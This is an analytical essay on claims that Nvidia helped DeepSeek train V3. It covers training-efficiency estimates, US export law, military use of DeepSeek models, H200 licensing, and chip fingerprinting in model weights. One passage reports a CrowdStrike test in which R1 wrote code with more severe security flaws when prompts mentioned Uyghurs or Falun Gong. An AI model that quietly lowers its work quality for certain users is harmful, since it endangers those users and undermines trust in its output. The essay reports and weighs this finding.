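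The V2 paper also allows an estimate of how much DeepSeek sped up training between the two models. V2 needed 172,800 GPU-hours per trillion tokens and V3 needed 180,000, but DeepSeek estimates that V3 takes 250 billion operations per token and V2 only 155 billion. Each H800 therefore did about 55 per cent more arithmetic per hour when training V3. At V2's speed, V3's pre-training would have taken about 4.1 million GPU-hours instead of 2.66 million.

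The difference, nearly 1.5 million GPU-hours, roughly measures DeepSeek's total gain between the two models, from all sources. The true gain may be larger, because V3's experts were spread over more servers, and with the old software V3 would probably have run more slowly than V2 did.

FP8 can explain much of the gain by itself, and DualPipe and the new communication code account for more. The lowest figure Huang gives for the gains his engineers often achieve, 50 per cent, is almost as large as the whole measured improvement. To have contributed that much, Nvidia's engineers would have had to be responsible for a large part of FP8, DualPipe or the communication code, and nothing in DeepSeek's published credits suggests that they were. A contribution of 5 or 10 per cent would fit the evidence much better.

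### The months in which advice could have mattered

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. The official training run would have taken 57 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, so it must have started by about 30 October, or earlier if the company paused for repairs or spent time testing the result. Before the run, DeepSeek's engineers had to choose the model's design, finish the training software and run their FP8 tests.

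If the relationship began in June, Nvidia had at most about five months to influence the design. Advice during the training run could still have helped with faults or made individual kernels faster, but only for the remaining tokens. A 10 per cent increase in speed halfway through the run would have saved about 120,000 GPU-hours.

In five months, DevTech engineers could have given useful advice on how to schedule work on Hopper chips, found a slow kernel or fixed a bug in NVSHMEM. DeepSeek already had a training system, so the two companies did not have to develop one from nothing in that short time.

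### Nvidia's later work on DeepSeek's code

Nvidia's engineers helped with DeepSeek's communication library after V3 came out. In *DeepEP*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) thank Nvidia's NCCL team for its support with DeepEP V2, the library's second version, and name four people by account name. DeepEP V2 replaces NVSHMEM with a newer part of NCCL that lets the chips start network transfers themselves.

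For training like V3's, DeepEP V2 uses four to six of a chip's processor blocks, compared with 24 for the first version, and is at least as fast. DeepSeek reserved 20 blocks for communication when it trained V3. Reserving only six would have left 126 for arithmetic instead of 112, an eighth more. That could have saved up to about 300,000 GPU-hours, but the part of NCCL that DeepEP V2 relies on arrived too late for V3.

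The acknowledgement also shows that DeepSeek is willing to thank Nvidia's engineers publicly, so their absence from the V3 report is slightly stronger evidence that they contributed little to the model. The comparison isn't exact, because programmers thank one another more freely on code pages than companies do in technical reports.

Nvidia also wrote HybridEP, which *DeepEP* lists as an experimental branch alongside others from Tencent and Ant Group. Lang (2026), in *NVIDIA Hybrid-EP Slashes MoE AI Training Communication Overhead by 14%*, reports that HybridEP makes training large mixture-of-experts models up to 14 per cent faster. Nvidia has also borrowed from DeepSeek, adapting some of DeepEP's code for NCCL, where all Nvidia's customers can use it.

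### What Nvidia did with the finished models

Moolenaar's second finding is that Nvidia proposed to package DeepSeek's model as a NIM, a ready-to-run container. At the end of January 2025, after R1 was complete, Nvidia released a NIM for it and said that a single server with its H200 chips could run the model at up to 3,872 tokens per second.

In the kernel experiment, Nvidia used R1 to write code. According to Nvidia's public post, its engineers gave R1 a description of the attention kernel they wanted. A checking program ran R1's code on an H100, analysed the result and wrote a new prompt, which R1 used to write another version. After fifteen minutes, this process had produced an improved kernel, and in some cases the results were better than kernels written by skilled engineers.

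Nvidia also tried the method on KernelBench, a set of programming problems from Stanford University. The method produced numerically correct kernels for all the problems at the easiest level and 96 per cent at the next. Correct kernels can still be slow, so these percentages do not measure how much computing time the method would save. DeepSeek began the official V3 run before R1 existed in its released form, and Nvidia published the experiment seven weeks after V3's release.

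Nvidia has also made DeepSeek's models faster to run. At its March 2025 conference, Huang presented new products as a way to speed up R1 (Chen, *Nvidia unveils new AI products that it says can help DeepSeek’s models*). Later that year, Nvidia published data showing that its latest server ran mixture-of-experts models, including two popular Chinese ones, ten times faster (ARY News, *Nvidia servers speed up AI models from China's Moonshoot AI and others*, 2025).

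Running models faster can reduce the cost of training later reasoning models, because they learn partly from answers they generate during training. It could not have reduced the cost of training V3, which was already trained, and post-training accounted for only 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours anyway.

Nvidia can also do this work without a developer's cooperation. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had withheld V4 from Nvidia while giving Huawei several weeks with it. According to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Beats Everyone To DeepSeek V4 With Day-0 Blackwell Support*, Nvidia still supported V4 on its Blackwell chips on the day of release. Records of Nvidia engineers tuning a DeepSeek model would therefore not prove that DeepSeek had asked them to, or even that the two companies were in contact.

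### Records that would show a decisive contribution

The most useful record would be measurements of training speed before and after a change that Nvidia proposed. A training step for V3 took about 20 seconds. If, for example, an email from September 2024 showed that an Nvidia engineer's code had cut it from 22 seconds to 20, the change would have saved about 270,000 GPU-hours, which Moolenaar could fairly attribute to Nvidia. Engineers who tune software routinely take such measurements, and Nvidia has published the speeds it reached when it trained the V3 design on 256 of its newer chips. If Nvidia's staff substantially sped up the original training, somebody probably recorded by how much.

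Several other records would also be strong evidence:

- code by Nvidia employees in DeepSeek's private training software, with dates before November 2024;
- messages in which Nvidia's engineers proposed DualPipe's schedule or the FP8 scaling method before DeepSeek had a working version; or
- unreleased software or confidential chip documentation that Nvidia gave to DeepSeek and that solved a problem in V3's training.

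None of these would settle whether DeepSeek could have managed alone. A long list of meetings and answered questions would show only that Nvidia supported its customer closely. To justify the word "enabled", the records would have to show that DeepSeek was stuck on an important problem, that Nvidia solved it, and that DeepSeek's own engineers had no workable alternative.

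## Export law and what was known about military use

On the public evidence, Nvidia's help to DeepSeek in 2024 was probably lawful, and Nvidia had little reason at the time to expect the Chinese military to use the result. Moolenaar concedes that no public information at the time identified DeepSeek as a military contractor, and he does not accuse Nvidia of breaking any rule. The help may have been unlawful if DeepSeek was using smuggled chips and Nvidia's engineers knew it.

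### What the export rules cover

The Export Administration Regulations mainly govern goods, software and technical information (which the rules call "technology"). They mostly do not cover services, as Learn Export Compliance's *Update on Restrictions on U.S. Persons Activities Under the Biden Administration* explains. A company needs no licence unless the regulations require one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibitions*.

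The regulations do cover a few activities directly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Activities of U.S. and foreign persons subject to the EAR* lists US persons' work connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and certain military-intelligence users, plus anything that an individual government order forbids. Advising a Chinese company on how to train a language model is not on the list. Such advice could still need a licence if the adviser:

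- passes on controlled software or technical information;
- services a chip, knowing that somebody exported it illegally; or
- knows that the work may help a weapons programme or military intelligence.

### Software and technical information

According to *Published*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, the regulations don't cover software and technical information that the public can get without restrictions on redistribution. The exceptions, for some encryption software and for files used to make guns, don't matter here. Nvidia's public CUTLASS code should qualify, as should a talk at an open conference. A free download doesn't qualify if its licence forbids users to redistribute it.

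Unpublished information needs a licence only if the Bureau controls that kind of information for that destination. Information for designing or making a restricted chip is controlled. But if an Nvidia engineer had privately explained the undocumented compiler bit that DeepSeek's engineers had to work out for themselves, that would have been information for using a chip. The regulations normally define "use" as six activities together: operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. In 2020 the Bureau made any one of them sufficient for its separate rule on military end uses, according to the Federal Register's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020). This change implies that one activity is not usually enough. Advice on making a chip run faster concerns only its operation, so it probably would not count as information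 for "use".

Nvidia has treated some support as needing permission. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that the company sought exemptions for its support activities when the government restricted the A100 in 2022. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022) reported that the government authorised exports needed to support American users of the A100 until March 2023. In its October 2023 filing, Nvidia warned that the new licence requirement might affect its ability to "support existing customers of covered products", which included the H800.

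These statements don't show that Nvidia needed a licence to answer a customer's questions. The 2022 authorisation was for exports. "Standard technical support" was not automatically exempt, because support can involve exporting replacement chips or unpublished software. A lawyer would have to see what Nvidia sent to DeepSeek to know whether any of the support needed a licence, and Moolenaar quotes nothing about that.

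The Bureau is more lenient about information received before a control took effect. Its *FAQs for Advanced Computing Rule* (2022) says that foreign nationals who lawfully received information before a new control do not need a licence to keep it, but do need one to receive different controlled information. By the same reasoning, DeepSeek could go on using H800 documentation it had before October 2023, but would have needed a licence to receive new controlled documentation in 2024.

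### Servicing chips that somebody exported illegally

General Prohibition Ten of the export regulations forbids anyone to sell, finance, store, use "or otherwise service" an item if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it. Whether the ban applies therefore depends on each chip's history. If DeepSeek bought its H800s while Nvidia could still export them to China, there was no violation for Nvidia's engineers to know about. The 2023 rule required a licence for new shipments but did not make earlier ones illegal.

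An H800 that entered China without a licence after the rule took effect would have a different legal status from one imported earlier, even though the chips are physically identical. The rules also cover some transfers within a country, so if a Chinese company imported an H800 legally and resold it to DeepSeek in 2024, the resale could also have been a violation.

It is less clear which kinds of help count as "servicing". Repairing a faulty server surely does, but general advice on writing fast code for Hopper chips is harder to tie to any particular chip, especially since it would help with both H800s and H100s.

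### Military and intelligence users

A separate rule covers help that involves no controlled item. The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* bars US persons from performing, without a licence, any contract or service that they know may assist end uses or users involving weapons of mass destruction, missiles in some countries, or military intelligence in China and several other countries. The Bureau reviews applications involving military intelligence with a presumption of denial.

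This rule covers the service itself, so it could apply even if Nvidia had used only published software. It applies to Nvidia as an American company, though a Chinese engineer employed by a Chinese subsidiary might not count as a US person.

The rule does not cover help to ordinary military users. In July 2024, a month after the communications between Nvidia and DeepSeek began, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed extending it to military end users and military production, but the text in force in August 2026 still doesn't mention them. So even if Nvidia had known in 2024 that Chinese military hospitals would use V3, this rule would probably not have required a licence for its advice. It could have required one if Nvidia had known that a military-intelligence unit would use V3.

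The older rule on military end use restricts exports of items that support the development, production or operation of military equipment. It does not restrict advice, and a general language model for civilian customers is not military equipment.

### The guidance of May 2025

On 13 May 2025 the Bureau issued guidance that bears directly on help of this kind. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) describes three activities that may need a licence:

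- exporting advanced chips to a company, such as a data-centre operator, that will use them to train AI models for Chinese parties;
- transferring chips already abroad to somebody who will use them for such training; and
- providing, as a US person, any support or service that may assist such training.

Under the condition stated before the list, all three items apply only if the person knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Apart from that condition, the item on support describes what Moolenaar says Nvidia did for DeepSeek.

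"Knowledge" is broader in export law than in ordinary speech because it includes awareness that something is highly probable, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard explains in *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*. The Bureau also warns exporters not to "self-blind", which means avoiding questions to keep from learning the answers.

The guidance came more than four months after DeepSeek released V3. It interprets existing rules, so the Bureau could in principle apply the same reading to 2024. But in 2024 Nvidia did not have the Bureau's specific warning that training AI models could enable such uses, and a company would find it much harder to claim ignorance after May 2025. The Bureau also said that it could put foreign developers on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, for training such models even if nobody had violated the rules.

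The House Select Committee on the CCP seems to have seen a gap in the law. Its April 2025 report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, recommended considering a requirement for chip makers to report the end users of their products, "including servicing support contracts". This would have let the Bureau see what Nvidia was doing for DeepSeek without a congressional inquiry.

### Did DeepSeek have restricted chips?

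In that report, the committee based its claim that DeepSeek uses tens of thousands of restricted chips on figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, which it shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed it. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 older A100s.

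| Chip | Estimated number | Could DeepSeek have obtained it lawfully in China? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Yes, High-Flyer bought these in 2021, before the controls |
| H800 | 10,000 | Yes, before the October 2023 rule took effect |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, still exportable when SemiAnalysis made its estimate |
| H100 | 10,000 | Very unlikely without a licence, since the controls date from 2022 |

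When SemiAnalysis made its estimate, 30,000 of the 60,000 chips were types that needed a licence, but DeepSeek and High-Flyer could have bought 20,000 of those before the restrictions. Only the H100s are possible evidence of smuggling, and DeepSeek may have rented them instead, because SemiAnalysis estimated what it had "access to" and Chinese companies could legally rent H100s in data centres abroad. The figures are an outside firm's estimates, not an inventory.

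In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. The official would not say whether the attempt had succeeded. Three other sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the ban, though far fewer than the 50,000 claimed by another AI company's chief executive.

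Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". It also said it does not support parties that have violated US export controls. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about its chips or the alleged shell companies.

The committee described a court case in Singapore less carefully than Reuters did. It wrote that Singapore had charged three people over illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Reuters reported that the charge was fraud and that Singaporean media had linked the case to DeepSeek. The committee also noted that the Commerce Department was investigating whether DeepSeek had illegally imported chips through Singapore.

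In another letter to Lutnick, dated 12 December 2025 and published by the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar wrote that DeepSeek was "now forced to rely on smuggled Nvidia chips" to train its models. His source was a Bloomberg article about a report in The Information. The allegation concerned DeepSeek's training in late 2025, not the earlier training of V3.

None of this shows that DeepSeek trained V3 on illegal chips. The official run used 2,048 H800s, about a fifth of the H800s in SemiAnalysis's estimate. But Nvidia's engineers might also have worked on other DeepSeek clusters. If they serviced H100s there knowing the chips had been smuggled, General Prohibition Ten would apply, even if the work was routine. Nvidia's records of which machines its engineers discussed or logged into would therefore matter more to an investigator than the quotations about V3's efficiency.

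In May 2026 the Bureau confirmed that exporters have needed licences since November 2023 to send advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But it did not require bona fide data-centre operators to stop using or servicing such chips because of the guidance, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). That leniency lasts "until further notice", so the Bureau evidently thinks it could restrict servicing.

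### Hospitals, planning offices and weapons

Moolenaar's evidence that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, used DeepSeek's models comes from two publications. The earlier, *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025), is a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. It relies on a South China Morning Post report of 23 March 2025 that PLA hospitals were using the models to suggest treatment plans to doctors, and that a defence mobilisation office in Nanjing had published a manual on using them to plan emergency evacuations. Moolenaar mentions the hospitals and planning offices in the main text of his letter, but "non-combat" appears only in a footnote, in the brief's title.

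His other source is *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation study of procurement records. Cheung and Lau found dozens of documents from the previous six months in which PLA bodies asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. They call adoption "nascent" and acknowledge that the number of documents is small for a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. They also quote Chinese military researchers who want to use DeepSeek for command, electronic warfare and drones. Other PLA experts worry about leaks, tests with too few samples, and unstable tactical advice, including "over-aggressive target assignments".

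Some of the military papers they cite are technically doubtful. Experts at a PLA artillery academy reportedly thought R1 was too large for small autonomous platforms and the "more compact" V3 was better suited. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so the two are the same size, and neither would fit in a small drone's memory. The experts may have meant one of DeepSeek's smaller models. Papers like these are good evidence of interest in DeepSeek, but they do little to show that any working weapon uses it.

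Other sources describe uses closer to combat. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that could carry out combat-support tasks by itself, according to a Reuters investigation in The Jerusalem Post. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said in May that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and Beihang University sought a patent on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms make decisions. Reuters could not verify the claimed speed or confirm that all the products described in the documents it saw existed.

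Intelligence work matters more than weapons of this kind under the rule on US persons' support. In March 2025, a military unit in Anhui asked for a cyber training system that could work with DeepSeek and perform "intelligent attack", according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Whether that counts as military intelligence would depend on the unit and its purpose, but it is legally a more serious example than a hospital using DeepSeek to suggest treatments.

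Moolenaar also writes that Chinese police are reportedly embedding DeepSeek in surveillance and predictive policing. Cheung and Lau describe systems for analysing faces, vehicles and crowds, but they say that most police applications are still pilots and that officers mainly use DeepSeek for basic tasks such as drafting documents.

### Downloading a model and buying from its maker

Anyone can download and run V3 or R1 without contacting DeepSeek, so a PLA hospital can use either model without being a DeepSeek customer.

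Most of the procurement evidence fits this pattern. Cheung and Lau found that private contractors had won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, whose computers mainly use Huawei processors. The PLA and Chinese arms companies have also very likely adapted models from foreign developers, according to Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, but that doesn't make those developers suppliers to the PLA.

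The State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to military and intelligence operations, beyond access to its open models. The official said that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions and that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and its affiliates. Reuters could not verify the records. In October 2025, a State Department spokesperson publicly repeated the accusation of willing support.

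The figure of 150 may be consistent with the "dozens" of documents that Cheung and Lau found and the dozen PLA tenders Reuters saw, because the official counted references, several of which can appear in one document, and included other organisations connected with the defence industry. But even 150 references would not show that DeepSeek was the seller. The claim about services to research institutions is more important, and the government has published no contract or date to support it.

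The distinction between downloading and buying matters less for Moolenaar's policy argument, because the PLA benefits either way if better training methods lead to a better free model. But help to Meta or any other developer that releases its models would benefit the PLA in the same way, and that benefit doesn't show that Nvidia's engineers knew they were helping a military user.

### What Nvidia could have known

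The communications began in June 2024, and DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December. All the dated evidence of military use is later.

| Date | Evidence | After V3's release |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Norinco's vehicle | 1–2 months |
| March 2025 | Hospitals, evacuation planning and the cyber training system | 2–3 months |
| May 2025 | Xi'an researchers' battle-planning system | 4–5 months |
| June 2025 | State Department official's statements to Reuters | 6 months |
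| October 2025 | Cheung and Lau's study and the Reuters investigation | 10 months |

The procurement references and technology services that the State Department official mentioned have no public dates, so some could go back to 2024. Nvidia would still have needed to know about them. When Reuters published the interview, US officials had not alleged that Nvidia knew.

Some of DeepSeek's connections were visible earlier. The committee pointed out that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had studied under an academic whose research included drone swarms, and that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had ties to a state-backed laboratory. A careful compliance officer might have asked more questions. But many engineers have had teachers who did military research, and such links fall well short of establishing a high probability that military intelligence would use V3.

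Moolenaar argues that military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing civilian technology into its armed forces, makes it impossible to tell commercial companies from military ones. If he is right, Nvidia could not have discovered the military use by checking its customer more carefully. His argument is therefore a stronger case for a broader ban on sales or support than for blaming Nvidia for its judgement in 2024.

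Nvidia has also described its support as a safeguard. In October 2025 its spokesman John Rizzo told Reuters that using restricted products for military purposes would be "a nonstarter, without support, software, or maintenance". That statement gives Moolenaar a reason to care about who receives Nvidia's support as well as its chips.

Nvidia would find it harder to claim that it knew of no military use when it gave later help. Its engineers assisted with the second version of DeepEP, DeepSeek's communication library, after V3 came out. Anyone at Nvidia who helped DeepSeek after June 2025 could have read the State Department official's accusation that DeepSeek was supporting Chinese intelligence operations. DeepSeek publishes DeepEP's code, which should put the code outside the export rules, but the rule on support for military intelligence would still apply to the engineers' work.

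## What the letter asked for and what has happened since

Moolenaar used the DeepSeek case to argue for strict limits on sales of a different chip, Nvidia's H200. His letter makes two requests of the Commerce Department, but neither concerns the kind of technical help he says Nvidia gave DeepSeek. By May 2026 the US government had approved H200 licences for some Chinese customers. In November, an analysis of DeepSeek's published models found strong signs that the company had used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Those chips need a US licence, and nobody is known to have received one.

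### The H200 rule

The H200 belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100 and H800 but has more memory. On 13 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule called *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Exporters still need a licence to send H200s to China, but the Bureau now grants licences on certain conditions. Moolenaar's letters describe two of them:

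- The exporter certifies that the chips will not serve military end users. The licence holder must not transfer them to prohibited users, such as the armed forces or security services, or let such users work on them remotely.
- The exporter certifies that the sale will not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity that their chips need.

Moolenaar first wrote about the condition on American supply, in a letter of 14 January also published by the House Select Committee on China. He praised the condition but explained why exporters might be unable to meet it. The H200 uses the same fast type of memory as Blackwell chips, and the three main manufacturers of that memory expected shortages throughout 2026. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Nvidia would have to make the other 1.3 million with memory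 that American customers also wanted.

The DeepSeek letter followed two weeks later and dealt with the military condition. Moolenaar called for rigorous enforcement "even if such enforcement effectively prevents H200 exports to the PRC altogether". He had evidently been looking for ways to limit these sales before he brought up DeepSeek. That helps explain why a letter about engineers' advice in 2024 ends with recommendations on chip sales in 2026, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

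### The argument from DeepSeek

In the letter published by the House Select Committee on China, the argument has four steps:

1. In 2024 Nvidia treated DeepSeek as a civilian customer, and nothing on the public record contradicted this.
2. The Chinese military later used DeepSeek's models.
3. So even Nvidia, the world's most valuable company, could not tell a civilian customer from a military one.
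4. The H200 rule asks exporters to make the same judgement, so their certificates may become "superficial formalities".

None of these steps depends on how much Nvidia helped DeepSeek. If Nvidia's engineers had only answered a few emails, the company would still have believed DeepSeek was a civilian company. The argument about certificates therefore doesn't rely on the two training quotations that match DeepSeek's own paper.

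Moolenaar gives two reasons to think that other exporters would make the same mistake. Under military-civil fusion, an exporter can learn little from a company's civilian business about who will eventually benefit from its work. Chinese law also compels companies to cooperate with state intelligence, so a buyer could sign an honest certificate and receive a demand from an intelligence agency months later. Checking the buyer's owners and past contracts wouldn't reveal a demand that the state hasn't made yet.

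Huang's testimony to Congress in December 2026 gives this some support. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang said he had no knowledge of China's Ministry of State Security or of the laws that require Chinese nationals to comply with the Party's demands. Nvidia's lawyers presumably know those laws, and a chief executive does not check customers personally. Still, a certificate is only as reliable as the enquiries behind it, and Moolenaar can fairly ask how seriously Nvidia's management takes those enquiries.

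Moolenaar's argument also supports a stricter rule than the one he requests. He writes that sales to seemingly civilian buyers in China will "inevitably result in a violation" of the military restrictions, then asks for guidance that would "effectively and reliably" prevent military users from getting access. If violations are inevitable, only an instruction to refuse every licence could do that.

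### A certificate covers chips, not models

DeepSeek is a poor example of a case where a certificate would have failed. The military condition in the H200 rule concerns who uses the chips, but the military hospitals used DeepSeek's models, which also run on other hardware, including Huawei's.

Moolenaar wants to prevent "the type of access the PLA gained from DeepSeek", but as far as anyone has shown, this was access to a model. If DeepSeek had certified in 2023 that no military user would have access to its H800s, the certificate could well have been true on the public evidence, and the PLA could still have downloaded V3. A possible exception is the services to military research institutions that the State Department official alleged, which could have involved DeepSeek's own chips.

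To stop armies from using such models, the rule would have to govern what buyers do with the models they train, for example by forbidding them to publish the weights (the trained parameters). Even then, the PLA could download American models such as Llama.

The case does support a simpler argument for selling Chinese developers fewer chips, which is that the PLA benefits from any good free model, even when the buyer and exporter are honest and the certificate is accurate. This argument doesn't require anybody to have misjudged DeepSeek. It is stronger than the argument about certificates, but it means treating every Chinese developer of free models as a military risk, a drawback Moolenaar doesn't discuss.

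### Does China need the chips?

Nvidia responded to the letter by saying that the Chinese military has plenty of domestic chips. In May 2026, Huang said that China as a whole has enough chips, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. If he is right, refusing to sell H200s costs Nvidia revenue and does little to slow China down.

The claim is plausible for the best-documented military uses. A hospital needs only a few servers to run a downloaded model, and Chinese companies can supply them. The claim is much less plausible for companies that train large models. Chinese customers probably wouldn't have ordered two million H200s if domestic chips met their needs, although buyers often order more than they want during a shortage. Some have apparently gone to considerable trouble to use Blackwell chips.

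### The request about Chinese models in the United States

Moolenaar also asked the Commerce Department's Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, which can restrict foreign technology in the United States, to propose rules on the American use of Chinese AI models. He named DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. This second request has even less to do with training than the first, but it relates to Nvidia because he found that the company had proposed to package DeepSeek's model for business customers.

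Moolenaar's evidence is a test that the security company CrowdStrike published in November 2025. CrowdStrike ran the full 671-billion-parameter version of R1 on its own computer, so DeepSeek could not have altered the answers along the way. R1 wrote code about as well as Western models. But when a prompt mentioned a subject the Communist Party probably considers sensitive, the code was up to 50 per cent more likely to have severe security flaws. According to Moolenaar, this happened when users presented themselves as connected with the Uyghurs or the spiritual movement Falun Gong.

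The 50 per cent appears to be a relative increase. For example, if 20 of every 100 programs had a severe flaw with ordinary prompts, 30 would have one with the worst of the sensitive prompts. CrowdStrike could not determine the cause. DeepSeek might have deliberately trained R1 to write more flawed code for these prompts, but training a model to avoid certain subjects could also unintentionally make it perform worse when they come up.

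Moolenaar warns of a "systemic cyber security risk across American industries", which goes well beyond what the test showed. A programmer at an American bank rarely has a reason to mention Falun Gong when asking for code. The test also covered only one model from DeepSeek, and none from Alibaba or Tencent. But if the wording of a prompt can change the quality of R1's code, other words might have similar effects that nobody has tested for. Companies therefore have good reason to check code from any model before they use it in important systems.

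### What the government did

Moolenaar asked for a briefing by 13 February 2026 on both requests and on how the department would enforce the H200 rule. Whether or not he got one, the government did not stop the sales. Fox Business reported in May that the government had approved H200 licences for select Chinese clients, after Huang travelled to Beijing with President Trump. But Huang said at about that time that Nvidia's forecast included no contribution from China.

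The Bureau's May guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries did not help with the military condition. An exporter can usually find out where a buyer's parent company is based, but it is harder to find out whether the buyer will serve the military, which was the problem Moolenaar had raised.

His second request had more support by the summer. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (July 2026) describes a growing campaign to ban Chinese open models, whose supporters include Trump officials and American AI companies. Huang opposed the ban and said excellent open models "should be used". Nvidia has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells chips to anyone who runs these models, and so do the American companies that compete with these models.

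Neither request would restrict technical support. The letter's first finding is about support, but Moolenaar did not repeat the committee's 2025 recommendation on reporting support contracts. By August 2026, the Bureau had not put into force its 2024 proposal on services to military users, so general advice to a civilian AI developer in China was still subject to much the same rules as in 2024.

Legislation has also focused on chips. The GAIN AI Act, which has sponsors from both parties in both houses, would guarantee American customers a sufficient supply, much as the H200 rule does. On 4 December 2026 Moolenaar and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Congress must pass export control legislation before the end of the year.

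### DeepSeek's V4, Nvidia and Huawei

DeepSeek reportedly withheld V4, its next large model, from Nvidia and gave Huawei early access. If DeepSeek had depended on Nvidia's engineers, it would have had good reason to involve them in the model.

Huawei's early access was for running the finished model. A senior US official told Reuters that the model was trained on banned Nvidia chips, according to TBPN Digest's *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, because DeepSeek could have trained V4 on Nvidia chips, using its own and public software, and then given only Huawei time to tune the finished model.

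Keeping V4 from Nvidia made little difference to people who wanted to run it on Nvidia's chips. SGLang, an open-source program for running models, supported V4 at its release on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, AMD's chips and NPUs, a class that includes Huawei's AI processors (LMSYS, 2026). It relied partly on code DeepSeek had published, including DeepGEMM and DeepEP. By the end of June, Nvidia's software tuning had cut the cost per token on Blackwell by a factor of up to five (Mujtaba, 2026).

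This makes Huang's claims about his engineers more credible, at least for running models. But V4 had only just come out and used new attention methods, so the first software for it probably left a lot of room for improvement. The team that wrote V3's training software had already trained V2 on the same chips, so Nvidia would have had much less to improve.

The V4 episode suggests that by early 2026 DeepSeek did not think it needed to work closely with Nvidia. It is weaker evidence about 2024, when DeepSeek had less experience and less political reason to avoid doing so.

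### Traces of Blackwell chips in the weights

The allegation about Blackwell rested on an unnamed official until 12 November 2026, when Will DePue published technical evidence for it. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, describes DePue as a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs. The evidence comes entirely from the published weights.

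The method relies on how training starts, when a developer fills the model's tables with random numbers. A program calculates these from a starting number, called the seed, so the same seed always gives the same numbers on the same type of chip. But a GPU divides the job among many threads, and the number of threads depends on how many processor blocks the chip has. A different chip therefore puts the numbers in a different order.

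As a simplified example, suppose every block produces its own stream of numbers and the chip takes one from each stream in turn. The 140th number in a table would then be the second one from stream 8 on an H800 with 132 blocks, but the first one from stream 140 on a Blackwell chip with 148 blocks.

Training adjusts all these numbers but leaves faint traces of the original values. DePue's group searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for those that best reproduced the traces. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* gives these results for DeepSeek, along with estimates of how many chips each training run needed:

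| Model | Matching chips | Processor blocks | Estimated number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | Hopper | 132 | 2,000–2,500 (DeepSeek reported 2,048) |
| V4-Flash | Blackwell B200 or B300 | 148 | 1,000–1,500 |
| V4-Pro | Blackwell GB200 or GB300 | 152 | 2,000–2,500 |

The estimates in the last column are rough. For V4-Pro, the full range is 750 to 6,000 chips.

#### How strong the match is

With trillions of attempts, some combinations will match by luck. Unemployment Labs expected the luckiest to reach about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation. The best evidence for each of the six Blackwell models it identified, from four Chinese companies, was between 49 and 1,385 sigma, which is too high for chance to be a realistic explanation.

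The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. One was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, which matched the 152 blocks of the GB200, the chip Nvidia had named. For V4-Flash, the group reproduced the match on a physical Blackwell chip and ruled out the only alternative it had found, specially configured AMD hardware. It did not rule out AMD hardware for V4-Pro but considers it very unlikely.

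#### What the match leaves open

The traces show which kind of chip created the starting values. A developer could create them on one machine and train the model on another, so Unemployment Labs says its findings support the inference that the model was trained on the same kind of chip, but don't prove it. It would be odd to go to that trouble, though, and the US official's account also supports the inference.

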